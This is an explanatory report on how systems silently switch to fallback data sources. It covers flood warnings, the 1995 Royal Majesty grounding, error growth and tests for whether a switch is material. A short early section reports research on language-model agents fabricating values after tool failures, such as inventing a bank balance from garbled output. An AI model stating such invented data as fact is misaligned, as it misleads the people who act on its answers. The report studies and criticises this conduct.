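# Telling decision-makers when an AI system has switched to a fallback data source

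## What it means for an AI system to switch data sources

AI systems that advise people or act for them depend on data from sources such as sensors, databases and online services. When one of these sources fails, many systems switch to a fallback, such as a second sensor, an old value or an estimate. The person relying on the output may not find out about the switch.

Suppose that a river town has a flood-warning system. A gauge under the bridge measures the water level, a model turns recent readings into a forecast, and a screen shows the emergency manager the current level. She plans to evacuate the low streets if it reaches 4.0 metres. One night a floating tree tears the gauge off its mount. When no reading arrives, the software estimates the level from rainfall. The screen shows this estimate, 3.6 metres, in the same place, typeface and colour as the gauge readings, and she decides to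 wait. The gauge was accurate to a couple of centimetres, but the estimate may be off by half a metre, so the water may already be above her limit.

The gauge is the *primary source*, the data source that the designers built and tested the system to use for this output. The rainfall calculation is the *fallback source*, which the system uses when the primary source is missing or unusable. A *substitution* occurs when the system uses fallback data instead of primary data to produce an output. The emergency manager is the *decision-maker*, the person who acts on the output, not one of the engineers who maintain the system. Her case is a *material substitution*, one that could change what the decision-maker ought to do. The same switch would be harmless on a dry day with the river at 1.2 metres.

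### From the sensor to the screen

Most such systems move data through four stages. A feed delivers raw readings, preprocessing software cleans and formats them for the model, the model computes something from them, and a display shows the result to a person. *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (Nevo, Morin and colleagues, 2021) describes one example, Google's flood-warning service, and reports that in the 2021 monsoon season it covered parts of India and Bangladesh with more than 350 million inhabitants and sent over 100 million alerts. Water levels arrive every hour from outside providers such as national water authorities. Software corrects typical manual errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, and checks for implausible jumps. It fills short gaps by linear interpolation, drawing a straight line between the readings on either side. The readings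 then go to a forecasting model, and if the highest forecast level passes the gauge's warning threshold, the service maps the expected flood and sends alerts. A substitution can therefore happen at the first stage, before any machine learning, and carry through to every later stage.

On its own, a language model can draw only on what it learned from its training text and the text it is given. It needs tools to get current data. A *tool call* is a structured request that the model writes and ordinary software carries out, such as a request for the latest level at a named station. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, express this sequence as functions. Given a user's query $q$, the operator's instructions $s$ and a set of tools, the model picks a tool $\tau$ and writes a call $c$. The tool returns a payload $z = \tau(c)$, and the model writes its response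 from $q$, $s$, $c$ and $z$.

An *agent* is a language model that works in steps and calls outside tools to get data or to act. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word only for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use, and calls a system a "workflow" if a programmer has fixed its path in advance. The distinction matters for fallback because somebody could decide beforehand what a workflow does when a source fails, whereas an agent may choose what to do when the failure happens.

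The *response envelope* is the status information around the payload, such as "ok" or "error". In the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools, a field named isError is true if the tool failed and false if it succeeded. According to the protocol's *Errors* page, a tool error comes back as an ordinary result that the model can read, while an error in the protocol itself never reaches the model.

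The envelope can also be wrong. Sethi and colleagues set $V_q(z) = 1$ if the payload contains valid, usable data for the query and $V_q(z) = 0$ if it does not. When $V_q(z) = 0$, the failure is *signalled* if the source reports the problem, for example with an error status, and *unsignalled* if the envelope still reads "ok". Six of the eight failure types in their benchmark are unsignalled: the value is redacted, corrupted, out of date, empty, cut off, or absent because the response lacks the right field. Pandruju (2026), in *AI Doesn't Break Where You Think*, describes the same problem from a practitioner's perspective. When an internal service fails silently, a company's assistant still produces an answer. In her judgement, what looks like the model's mistake is often an upstream fault, though she gives no counts.

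### What systems fall back on

Fallback sources differ in how much the output still reflects current conditions. The source closest to the primary is a *duplicate sensor*, such as a second gauge of the same make on the same bridge, which measures the same thing in the same place at the same time.

The next fallback is a *different kind of sensor*. If the electronic recorder fails, someone can read the painted scale at the river, and South Africa's Department of Water and Sanitation has separate codes for these gauge-plate readings. Google's flood model uses weather data from four providers, any of which can drop out. Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to deal w___ missing input data* that the operational version converts each provider's data into a numerical summary of the same size and averages the summaries of the data that arrived. Similarly, *EffGen* (2026), a software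 framework for agents built on small language models, tries other tools with similar capabilities when the primary tool fails.

A system can also repeat the *last known value*. The South African department's code 130 means "Used previous week's level as an estimate for this week". A *stale value* is one that was once correct but is still displayed after it should have been refreshed. On a fast-rising river, its error grows by the minute, but the value still looks plausible.

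*Imputation* means filling in a missing input with an estimate, such as an average. Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, write that the standard practice in road-traffic forecasting is to replace a failed detector's readings with a statistic from the training data, typically that detector's own average, which the model then treats as a real reading. If the model pools data from all detectors, this also worsens forecasts for roads whose own detectors work. On one highway network, the pooled model had a 42.9 percent accuracy advantage over a model that treats each detector separately, but it was 7.4 percent worse when half the detectors had failed.

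A *model estimate* is a calculation of the missing quantity from other evidence, as in the town with the lost gauge. In *Data assimilation and autoregression for using near-real-time streamflow observations*, Nearing, Klotz and colleagues (2022) used estimates to predict river flow. Where a recent measurement was missing, they gave the model its own earlier prediction instead. Predictions were less accurate without measurements. Across 531 river basins in the United States, the median Nash–Sutcliffe score was 0.879 with the previous day's measured flow and 0.796 for a model that used no flow measurements. On this scale, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. Their method also gives the model a binary flag for whether each value was observed or predicted. This is a simple *quality flag*, a machine-readable mark that travels with a value and records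 whether it is measured, old, estimated or invalid. Showing the flag to the person who reads the forecast has to be designed separately.

*A language model's memory* is a more extreme kind of fallback source. Suppose an agent looks up tonight's river level and the tool returns nothing. The agent answers with the usual level for April, because a web page in its training text gave that figure years ago. Nobody can now identify that page or tell when it was written.

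The most extreme case is *invented data*. Sethi and colleagues give the example of a banking agent that asks for a balance, receives the characters "#Zx!!" with an "ok" status, and replies that the balance is $4,182.30. *Fabrication* is a wider term for a value stated as fact that the data the system received does not support. The invented balance is fabrication, and so is the April level if the agent presents it as tonight's reading.

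A fallback's distance from the original source limits which changes its output can reflect. If the dam upstream breaks tonight, a seasonal average will not show the change in river level that a duplicate gauge would detect. But a more distant fallback is not always less accurate. On a slow river, last week's level may be more accurate than a badly placed second gauge, and a good model estimate may be more accurate than both.

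### When a substitution is silent

A *notice* is the message, label or alarm that tells the decision-maker about a substitution. A *silent substitution* is one for which no notice reaches the person relying on the output in a form they can recognize in time. A substitution is silent if it appears only in a log file for engineers or in a line of the manual about what the software does when readings stop, because the emergency manager could not have seen either at two in the morning.

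General disclaimers are also insufficient. The *Provisional Data Statement* from the United States Geological Survey, which runs many of the country's river gauges, warns that provisional data may be inaccurate because of instrument malfunctions. This warning applies to all provisional readings, so it does not identify which ones are wrong.

Marking individual values works better, up to a point. When the South African department carries over last week's level, it marks the figure with the letter E. But E also marks audited estimates, unaudited estimates, and estimates that staff have checked but not yet audited. A reader who sees only the letter learns that the figure is an estimate, but not that it is a week old, which bears on the decision.

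The same software can handle different kinds of fallback differently. When some of several cooperating agents fail, *EffGen* notes which subtasks failed and attaches caveats to the partial answer. In its code example for switching tools, a comment leaves the matter to "the agent/router layer", so what the user learns depends on what that layer passes on.

### Outages, wrong answers and redesigned models

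In a plain outage, nothing replaces the missing data. *How Web Flags help the public understand our data* (Redinger and Hopkins, 2021) shows that USGS marks missing readings on its public graphs with a greyed-out stretch or a coloured band, and a label such as "Temporarily Unavailable" or "Equipment Malfunction". During the Texas floods of 4 July 2025, USGS's *PROJECT ALERT NOTICE (TX) Heavy Rainfall Overnight* (2025) listed the gauge on the Guadalupe River at Hunt as not reporting and the site as inaccessible. Anyone who read the notice knew that they had no water level for Hunt.

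Systems should keep their fallbacks and report when they use them, because a system without one can fail whenever an input is missing. A few systems do fail this way. The rainfall method in *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created From Hourly Probabilities* (2026) returns no six-hour forecast if one of its six hourly inputs is missing, and its developers consider this a defect to fix before operational use. Gauch and colleagues explain that flood models of their type typically take in the past 365 days of weather, so without a fallback, a single missing day would break the model for the whole of the following year. Upstream Tech's *Data Assimilation and Autoregression for Using Near-Real-Time Streamflow Observations* rightly presents continued prediction during gauge outages as an advantage of the company's river forecasts.

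A source can also return wrong data without reporting an error. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent a commercial people-search service several versions of one query. A search for people with the seniority "vp" at companies in a given size range found 28,417. With "vice_president" instead, it found zero. With the size range in the wrong format, the server ignored the range and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no range. Every response carried a success status. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, calls such failures quiet and those with an error message loud. No substitution has happened yet, because the bad data came from the primary source. A substitution happens when a check catches the bad value and software replaces it with another.

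Finally, developers also change their systems on purpose. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes that AI systems can stop drawing on sources they once relied on heavily, without any announcement, as seems to have happened with ChatGPT and the discussion site Reddit. Users may well want to know about such a change. But nothing has failed, and the new mix of sources is now the normal one, so a label on a single answer would be the wrong way to tell them, and a public record of changes would be better.

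### Four links between the failure and the decision

For the emergency manager to learn about her gauge and do something about it, four things must all happen:

1. The system detects the failure. This is easy if the gauge stops transmitting, and much harder if it lies in the mud and keeps sending 1.8 metres.
2. The record of the failure survives processing. Preprocessing software may mark the level as estimated, but a model that takes in numbers and puts out numbers will drop the mark unless somebody has built a way through for it.
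3. Software or a person puts the record into words or symbols, for example "gauge lost 02:10, level estimated".
4. The manager takes it in and acts on it, perhaps by sending someone to the bridge with a torch.

The chain works only if all four links hold, so it can fail often even when each link is fairly reliable. If each link holds 90 percent of the time, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain holds in $0.9^4$, or about 66 percent, of cases.

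Improving one step does not necessarily improve the next. Kraishan injected faults into the tools of six language models and measured noticing separately from responding. Models with a built-in reasoning phase noticed problems less often than their counterparts without one, by 9.3 percentage points. They changed their plan more often, by 10.4 points, but recovered no better. The study tested agents rather than people, but Kraishan took the distinction from research on human operators, which treats failing to notice a malfunction and failing to respond to it as separate problems.

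The sections below cover this chain from detection to response, then the design of notices and the relevant law. They start with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground in 1995 after its satellite navigation receiver switched to an estimated position, and the question of when such a switch should change a decision.

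## The grounding of the Royal Majesty in 1995

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a sandbank about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The night was clear and the sea calm, and the officers believed that the ship was in the deep-water lane to Boston, about 17 nautical miles (31 kilometres) from its actual position. Nobody was hurt, and five tugs pulled the ship off the next day. The grounding caused about $2 million in damage to the ship and about $5 million in lost revenue.

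The fullest account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the National Transportation Safety Board, a United States agency that investigates transport accidents. The ship grounded in international waters, where the agency had no jurisdiction, so its investigators took part in a Coast Guard inquiry and could not subpoena records themselves. Much of what is known about the officers' actions comes from their own testimony, but the timing of the failure comes from the bell log, a machine on the bridge that automatically recorded course and speed.

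### A loose cable

The ship got her position mainly from a Raytheon satellite navigation (GPS) receiver, which was accurate to within 100 metres. The receiver sent each position to an autopilot, the STN Atlas NACOS 25, which compared it with a programmed route and steered to correct for wind and current.

The receiver's antenna stood on the roof of the bridge. The cruise line had moved it in February 1995 because the ship's own structure sometimes blocked its view of the satellites. Its cable ran unprotected across the roof, where crew members occasionally walked, and someone had painted over it at least twice. The NTSB could not establish what pulled the cable loose. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, suggest that a crew member lowering flags after departure may have tripped over it, which would fit the timing but is a guess.

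The Royal Majesty left Bermuda at noon on 9 June. At 12:52, the bell log, which took its data from the GPS receiver, began to record courses of 197° and 000° while the ship was heading 333°. The satellite signal came back at 13:09 for less than three minutes and did not return again. The log then recorded a speed of 12.7 knots (nautical miles per hour) until the ship reached Boston on 12 June, even though the ship spent almost a day of that time on the sandbank.

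### Dead reckoning and the 17-mile error

Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a position from a known starting point and the heading and speed since then. A ship that steers due north at 15 knots for two hours should end up 30 miles north of its starting point. The receiver got the heading from the ship's gyrocompass and the speed from its speed log. But a compass shows where the bow points, and wind or current can carry a ship sideways without turning the bow. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an urgent letter sent two months after the accident, traces the error to this sideways drift, which dead reckoning did not account for.

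Let $p_0$ be the last satellite position, $v$ the velocity calculated from compass and speed log, and $d$ the additional velocity from wind and current. The true position and the dead-reckoned position after time $t$ are then

$$p_{\text{true}}(t) = p_0 + \int_0^t (v + d)\,ds, \qquad p_{\text{DR}}(t) = p_0 + \int_0^t v\,ds.$$

The error is the difference between them, $\int_0^t d\,ds$. Nothing in the calculation corrects this error, so a steady drift makes it grow for as long as the ship is at sea.

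From the first loss of signal at 12:52 to the grounding at 22:25 the next day is 33 hours and 33 minutes. The average drift was therefore

$$\frac{17 \text{ nautical miles}}{33.55 \text{ hours}} \approx 0.51 \text{ knots},$$

or a little under one kilometre per hour. This is plausible given the weather. NTSB calculated that the wind, which averaged about 16 knots from the east-northeast, could have created a current of 0.32 knots. Over the whole period, that accounts for about 11 of the 17 miles. The wind also pushed directly on the ship's tall sides.

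The drift was almost at right angles to the ship's course. At her average speed of about 19 knots, it turned her path by roughly a degree and a half, too little for anyone aboard to feel. The autopilot could easily have corrected this with satellite positions, but it made no correction because the ship appeared to be on her route according to the dead-reckoned positions it was using.

### Where the warning got lost

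The receiver detected its own failure. When investigators broke the antenna connection in tests after the accident, the receiver changed mode within two or three seconds. The officers noticed none of the four signals it gave: a sound, two marks on its screen, a change in the status data it sent to the autopilot, and an electrical switch that could set off an external alarm.

The sound was a series of chirps lasting one second in total and about as loud as a wristwatch alarm. The receiver sat on a chart table behind a wall, about 15 feet behind the console where the officers worked. Lützhöft and Dekker argue that the bustle of departure could have drowned out the chirps. The timing only partly supports this. The harbour pilot had left at about 12:30, some twenty minutes before the first loss of signal, but the ship was still turning onto her main course shortly before 13:00.

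The installer had not connected anything to the external alarm switch. The NTSB concluded that a loud external alarm, or a chirp that continued until somebody silenced it, would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda.

The marks on the receiver's screen were "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", for solution, which meant that the receiver could not calculate a satellite position. They stayed on for the rest of the voyage. The screen measured 3 by 3.5 inches, and the marks were about one-sixth the size of the coordinates, which looked the same as before. The captain required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, and they copied the coordinates from this screen. If they kept to the routine, they looked at the screen more than thirty times. All three watch officers testified they had not seen the marks, although they knew what "DR" and "SOL"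 meant. The crew noticed the marks immediately after the grounding.

Lützhöft and Dekker explain this by distinguishing data that are available from data that people can observe in the course of their work. An officer who walks to the chart table to fetch two coordinates notices only those. The NTSB adds that the marks had appeared many times before, during brief signal losses, and that the officers may have learned to pay them little attention.

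A radar screen at the console showed a map with the ship's position and planned route. When the data changed from satellite positions to estimates, the screen switched over "without changing its display in any perceivable way", according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association.

The autopilot checked for bad GPS data by continuously calculating its own dead-reckoned position and sounding a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But after the cable came loose, the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed log. Both devices were calculating $p_{\text{DR}}$, so the difference between their positions stayed close to zero. At the average rate of drift, the true error passed 200 metres after about 13 minutes.

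The officers relied on this alarm because it had usually gone off during earlier signal losses, which they called "chopping", when the calculated position jumped around and the map jerked across the screen. They had learned to expect the alarm whenever the GPS was wrong. The NTSB calls this *primary/backup inversion*, a term from the researchers Wiener and Curry for when people come to depend on a backup alarm and stop watching the primary indicators, in this case the two marks. The loose cable made the position change smoothly instead of jumping, so it did not trigger the alarm.

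### Two readings of one data standard

The receiver also sent the autopilot an early form of quality flag, but STN Atlas had not programmed it to read the flag. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the National Marine Electronics Association (NMEA), whose data standard both devices used, explains how this happened.

Under the NMEA 0183 standard, devices exchange short messages called sentences. Each sentence includes a code for the type of "talker", the device that sent it. GP stands for a GPS receiver and II for an integrated instrument, which can combine several positioning methods. An integrated instrument could send a further sentence to identify its current method, with codes for GPS and for four radio navigation systems. The standard had no code for dead reckoning, because its developers had not considered that a receiver might use it.

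Raytheon's designers therefore had their receiver identify itself as GP in both modes. The receiver marked dead-reckoned positions by switching the status bits in the data from "valid" to "invalid", and the designers assumed any device using the positions would check these bits.

STN Atlas's designers expected a device labelled GP to send only satellite positions. They thought a failing GPS receiver would leave the position fields empty, stop transmitting, or repeat the same coordinates, so they programmed the autopilot to react to those signs but not to check the status bits. The Royal Majesty's receiver set the status bits to "invalid" but sent complete, steadily changing coordinates under a GP label, and the autopilot steered by them.

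A cruder fallback would have been easier to detect. When testers cut off the satellite signal, the compass and the speed log together, the receiver kept sending its last position unchanged. According to STN Atlas, a frozen position would have triggered the autopilot's alarm. The dead-reckoned position was more accurate than a frozen one, but it went undetected because it resembled real data so closely.

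The NTSB attributed the two companies' different designs to the gap in the standard, but it did not excuse STN Atlas, which had claimed compatibility with the standard and could have programmed its autopilot to read the status bits. While the ship was under construction, STN Atlas learned that Loran-C, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land, would back up the GPS, but nobody told the company that the cruise line had configured the receiver to fall back on dead reckoning instead.

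### The checks that the officers did not use

The officers had several ways to find their position without GPS. The most direct was the Loran-C receiver, which was also in the chart room. It showed the ship's correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned during the voyage. The autopilot could take positions from only one receiver at a time, so it never compared the two. The second officer regarded Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, and because he did not know that it had, he had no reason to check the Loran-C receiver.

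The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day, and that they differed by about a mile. This is hard to believe, because at the average rate of drift the gap at 17:00 would have been about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The hourly plots did not reveal the error, because the paper chart and the console map relied on the same wrong coordinates.

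*Buoys* gave the crew their next chance to notice that the ship was off course. A buoy called BA marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected BA to be, and it passed to port at 19:20. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but the GPS position showed the ship on her route, so he assumed that it was BA. It was probably another buoy, AR, which lies 15 miles from BA on a bearing of 248°. By then the ship had drifted about 15 miles in almost exactly that direction, so AR appeared when and where he expected BA. The chief officer did not tell the captain that he had failed to confirm the buoy visually.

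The second officer took over at 20:00 and never saw the next buoy, BB. When the captain asked about it, the second officer said he had seen it. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy.

The water depth could have alerted the officers perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding. They normally set the depth alarm to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. On this voyage it was still at 0 metres, the setting they used in port to stop it from sounding constantly. The ship crossed several shoals that would have triggered the alarm at its normal setting. The second officer could also have displayed the depth on the console by pressing a button.

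Radar would have shown Nantucket at a range of 12 miles, but the second officer reduced the range to 6 miles soon after he took over. When the captain ran to the bridge just before the grounding and set the other radar to 12 miles, he saw the island less than 10 miles away.

The lookouts also reported a yellow light at about 20:30 and then several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket and could not normally be seen from the traffic lanes. Shortly after 22:10, one of them reported blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the International Council of Cruise Lines notes that a chart would have shown him there was no shallow water in the lane where he thought he was.

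Two fishing boats noticed that the ship was in the wrong place. At 20:42, one of them began calling the "cruise boat" on the radio, and three minutes later the other called and gave the ship's position. Nobody replied. The NTSB considered the lack of a reply reasonable, even if the second officer was listening. The calls did not sound urgent, and the position given was about 17 miles from where he believed his ship was, so he would have had no reason to think they were meant for him.

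### The dispute over the cause

In its statement of probable cause, NTSB listed four things:

- the watch officers' over-reliance on the automated features of the bridge system
- the cruise line's failure to train them adequately in those features
- deficiencies in the design and implementation of the system and in the procedures for using it
- the second officer's failure to act on several cues that the ship was off course

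It also named inadequate international standards, both for training officers and for designing and testing such systems, as contributing factors.

The officers had little training on the system. Neither the captain nor any of the watch officers had served on a ship with an integrated bridge before the Royal Majesty. The second officer learned the system in three weeks on the job, with no checklist or exam, and began standing watch alone less than three weeks before the accident. STN Atlas sold classroom and simulator courses, but the cruise line had not bought any. The company's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that always worked.

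Jim Austin, a former naval officer who writes about ship collisions, argued in Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* that the investigators had focused on automation and neglected basic seamanship. In his view, the overriding cause was the failure to use all the available information. Watching the depth, setting the radar to a longer range and plotting Loran-C positions were all routine, and any of them would have shown the officers that something was wrong.

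This criticism fits the statement of probable cause better than it fits the rest of the investigation. Nine of the 22 formal conclusions deal with how the officers and the captain monitored the voyage. The NTSB also wrote in its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to Majesty Cruise Line that the grounding could have been avoided if the chief officer and the second officer had followed long-established practice when approaching land.

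Lützhöft and Dekker object for the opposite reason. They point out that the agency cited research on how automation shapes people's behaviour, but then attributed the accident to human shortcomings. They think it is more useful to ask why the officers' actions made sense to them at the time.

The evidence supports each side for a different part of the voyage. For the first 30 hours, the ship was in open ocean with no buoys or land to check against, and three watch officers and the captain all missed the switch. When four experienced people overlook the same marks, the marks' size and placement explain the failure better than one person's carelessness does, although regularly checking Loran-C would still have exposed the error. Seamanship matters more in the last three hours, because the layout of the bridge does not explain why the second officer reported a buoy he had not seen or why he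 ignored his lookouts.

The design failure was also the easier one to prevent. The officers understood the marks, so they would probably have known what to do if they had noticed them, and a loud alarm at 12:52 would have given them more than 33 hours to act. Good watchkeeping near Nantucket would also have prevented the grounding, but it would have left them much less time.

### What the investigators recommended

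On 9 August 1995, during the investigation, the NTSB urged the Coast Guard, four shipping associations, STN Atlas and the NMEA to warn operators and manufacturers about the accident and have them look for similar hidden failures. All the recipients took action that the NTSB found acceptable. In April 1997 it issued 28 further recommendations.

| Recipient | Numbers | What the agency asked for |
|---|---|---|
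| Majesty Cruise Line | M-97-1 to -4 | Formal training on the bridge system; use of more than one source for position; regular reviews of officers' performance; no exposed navigation cables |
| U.S. Coast Guard | M-97-5 to -11 | Proposals to the International Maritime Organization on training, bridge design, human factors and independent inspection; more research on automation; checks on foreign passenger ships |
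| STN Atlas | M-97-12 and -13 | Several independent position receivers, comparison between them, and alerts when accuracy, source or mode changes; a final failure analysis for each installation |
| Raytheon | M-97-14 and -15 | Receivers that identify themselves as integrated instruments and state their mode; alarms that continue until someone silences them |
| NMEA | M-97-16 to -18 | An explicit way to mark dead-reckoned positions in the data standard; prompt reporting of gaps in the standard; continuous alarms |
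| International Electrotechnical Commission | M-97-19 and -20 | The same changes to its own data standard, and the same reporting of gaps |
| International Council of Cruise Lines | M-97-21 to -26 | Advice to members on training, watchkeeping, cables, alarms and bridge design |
| International Chamber of Shipping and the tanker owners' association INTERTANKO | M-97-27 and -28 | Advice to members on alarms and bridge design |

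The bridge-design recommendations called for systems that monitor position data for failures and tell the crew about them. They also called for *failure modes and effects analysis*, in which engineers work out how each component can fail and how that would affect the whole system. The NTSB believed such an analysis would probably have exposed the problem on the Royal Majesty before she sailed.

By August 1995, the cruise line had replaced the GPS receiver with a Northstar model that cannot use dead reckoning. When the new receiver loses the satellite signal, it leaves the position fields empty. The NTSB expected this to set off the autopilot's alarm immediately. According to STN Atlas, empty fields also make the autopilot switch to its own dead reckoning and highlight the change on every navigation and radar display. The ship would still have an estimated position to steer by, and the officers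 would know it was an estimate.

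## Why the same output can call for a different decision

A navigator who steers by an estimated position needs to know roughly how far off that estimate may be. A fallback source usually has a larger error than the primary source, so the right decision can change even if the displayed output doesn't.

Part of the error may be random, so the value is too high about as often as too low. The *standard deviation* measures the typical size of such errors. A fallback can also add a *bias*, an error that pushes the value in the same direction every time.

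### How the error grows

Suppose that a river gauge fails at time 0 and that the river then rises at a steady rate $r$. If the display keeps showing the last known level, its error after $t$ hours is

$$e_{\text{held}}(t) = x(t) - x(0) = rt,$$

where $x(t)$ is the true level. With the river rising 10 centimetres an hour, the display is 40 centimetres too low after four hours. This is a bias in the dangerous direction.

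With dead reckoning at an estimated rate of change $\hat r$, the error is

$$e_{\text{DR}}(t) = (r - \hat r)\,t.$$

If the level is rising 10 centimetres an hour and the software estimates 8, the display is only 8 centimetres too low after four hours. But a constant error in the rate keeps adding up, as the Royal Majesty's drift did. If the hourly errors are instead random and independent, with standard deviation $s$, they partly cancel. The error in the level after $t$ hours then has standard deviation $s\sqrt{t}$, which doubles when the elapsed time quadruples.

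An imputed average behaves differently. Its error does not depend on how long ago the source failed. If the quantity varies with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average is typically wrong by about $\sigma$ from the first minute. Estimating the missing value from other measurements helps if those measurements are informative:

$$\text{SD}(e_{\text{imputed}}) = \sigma\sqrt{1 - R^2},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance that the other measurements explain. This share can be small. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, researchers tested how well they could estimate systolic blood pressure, which 761 patients lacked, from all their other data. $R^2$ was 0.11 and the typical error was 18.7 mmHg, the usual unit of blood pressure. Since $\sqrt{0.89} \approx 0.94$, the other data narrowed the spread by only about 6 percent, and the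 researchers left those patients out.

For a quantity that fluctuates around a stable average, the last known value is the better fallback at first, and the average is better later. If $\rho(t)$ is the correlation between two values measured $t$ apart, the held value's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho(t))}$. This exceeds $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the error from using the average, once the correlation drops below one half. Medical software often holds the last value, much as doctors do. For example, *Dynamic survival prediction of end-stage kidney disease using random survival forests* filled gaps in its test data with each patient's most recent result, because clinicians often rely on earlier results when new ones are unavailable.

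### A reading of 4.70 metres

Suppose that another river town lies behind a levee, an earth bank that the water overtops at 5.00 metres. It is dark, nobody is watching the levee, and the emergency manager's screen reads 4.70 metres. Gauge readings have an error with a standard deviation of 0.10 metres. For the fallback estimate, it is 0.40 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the reading, the chance that the river is overtopping the levee is

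$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{5.00 - 4.70}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. For the gauge, the top of the levee is 3 standard deviations above the reading, and $P$ is about 0.13 percent. For the fallback, it is only 0.75 standard deviations above, and $P$ is about 23 percent.

Suppose an evacuation costs 1 unit, a flood without an evacuation costs 20, and evacuating prevents the whole loss. If the probability of a flood is $P$, staying costs $20P$ on average, so the manager should evacuate if $20P > 1$, or $P$ is above 5 percent. In general, the threshold is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting prevents.

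| Reading | Source | Chance of overtopping | Expected cost of staying | Cost of evacuating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.70 m | Gauge | 0.13% | 0.03 | 1 | Stay |
| 4.70 m | Fallback | 23% | 4.5 | 1 | Evacuate |
| 3.00 m | Gauge | Practically zero | Practically zero | 1 | Stay |
| 3.00 m | Fallback | 0.00003% | Below 0.00001 | 1 | Stay |

At 4.70 metres, the manager should stay if the number comes from the gauge and evacuate if it comes from the fallback source. If she isn't told about the switch, she assumes it is a gauge reading and stays, at an expected cost of 4.5 evacuations. If she is told, she evacuates, at a cost of 1. The notice therefore saves about 3.5 times the cost of an evacuation. She might not learn this from experience, because the levee would hold in 77 percent of cases and staying would seem right.

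At 3.00 metres, the levee is five standard deviations above even the fallback estimate. The manager should stay whichever source produced the number, so a notice would not change the decision.

The decision at 4.70 metres reverses whenever a flood costs between about 4.4 and 740 times as much as an evacuation, so the result does not depend on the exact costs. Below that range she should stay even when relying on the fallback, and above it she should evacuate even when relying on the gauge. The normal distribution is a stronger assumption, since real instruments can produce large errors more often than it predicts. But even if the gauge's 0.13 percent chance of a flood were ten times too low, the true chance would be 1.3 percent, still well under the 5 percent threshold.

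A bias can matter as much as a wider spread. If the fallback also reads 0.20 metres too low on average, the chance of overtopping rises from 23 to 40 percent. If it reads 0.40 metres too high, the chance falls to 4 percent and the manager should stay. If she knew only that the number was an estimate, she would evacuate unnecessarily, so she also needs to be told about any known bias.

### How to test whether a substitution is material

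The example suggests testing whether a substitution is material by recomputing the output across the range of plausible values for the replaced input and checking whether the recommended action changes. Let $u$ be the replaced input, $v$ the other inputs, $f$ the model that computes the output, and $a$ the rule that turns an output into an action. The substitution is material if $a(f(u,v))$ is not the same for every $u$ in the plausible range.

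The right width for the range depends on the costs. With a threshold of 5 percent, the upper end should be the level that the river has a 5 percent chance of exceeding, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the reading. For the fallback, that adds 0.66 metres. At a reading of 4.70 metres, the river could be at 5.36, which is over the levee, so the substitution is material. At a reading of 3.00, it could be at 3.66, which is still safe. Designers who used the common 95 percent range, with 1.96 standard deviations on each side, would flag somewhat more cases than necessary. For example, at a reading of 4.30 metres, that range reaches 5.08, although the chance of overtopping is only 4 percent.

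By the same arithmetic, the manager should evacuate from about 4.84 metres on gauge data and from about 4.34 metres on fallback data. The switch reverses her decision only between those levels. Just above 4.84 metres, she should evacuate on either source. The test still flags the substitution there because the true level may be safe, but a notice helps only by prompting a check that could show the evacuation is unnecessary.

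To run this test, designers have to measure the fallback's error by comparing it with the primary source while both are working. They also need to know which decision the output will inform. A fallback reading of 3.00 metres makes no difference to the emergency manager, but a farmer whose sheep graze on a meadow that floods at 3.20 metres faces a 31 percent chance that the meadow is already under water. Both can use the same forecast, but the substitution is material only to the farmer.

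When a model has many inputs, checking only the two ends of the range can miss values in between that call for a different action. If several inputs are missing at once, the software should vary them together.

### Filled-in values in medical risk calculators

Like flood managers, doctors who use risk calculators act if a number passes a threshold, and the inputs are often incomplete. In *Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators*, Mühlemann, Stange and colleagues (2025) measured how often imputation moves patients across the threshold. They used SCORE2, a European calculator of ten-year cardiovascular disease risk, and data from 359 women aged 40 to 69 at the university hospital in Bern. They calculated each woman's risk from her complete measurements, then estimated it again as if her blood pressure and two cholesterol values were unknown.

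With full data, the calculator put 26 women above 5 percent risk. When the researchers replaced the three missing inputs with sample averages, 16 of the 26 fell below 5 percent, and none of the other 333 women rose above it. The errors all went in the same direction because the averages replaced the measurements that had put many of these women at high risk. The group is small, and the researchers compared the results with the calculator's own full-data results, not with who later fell ill.

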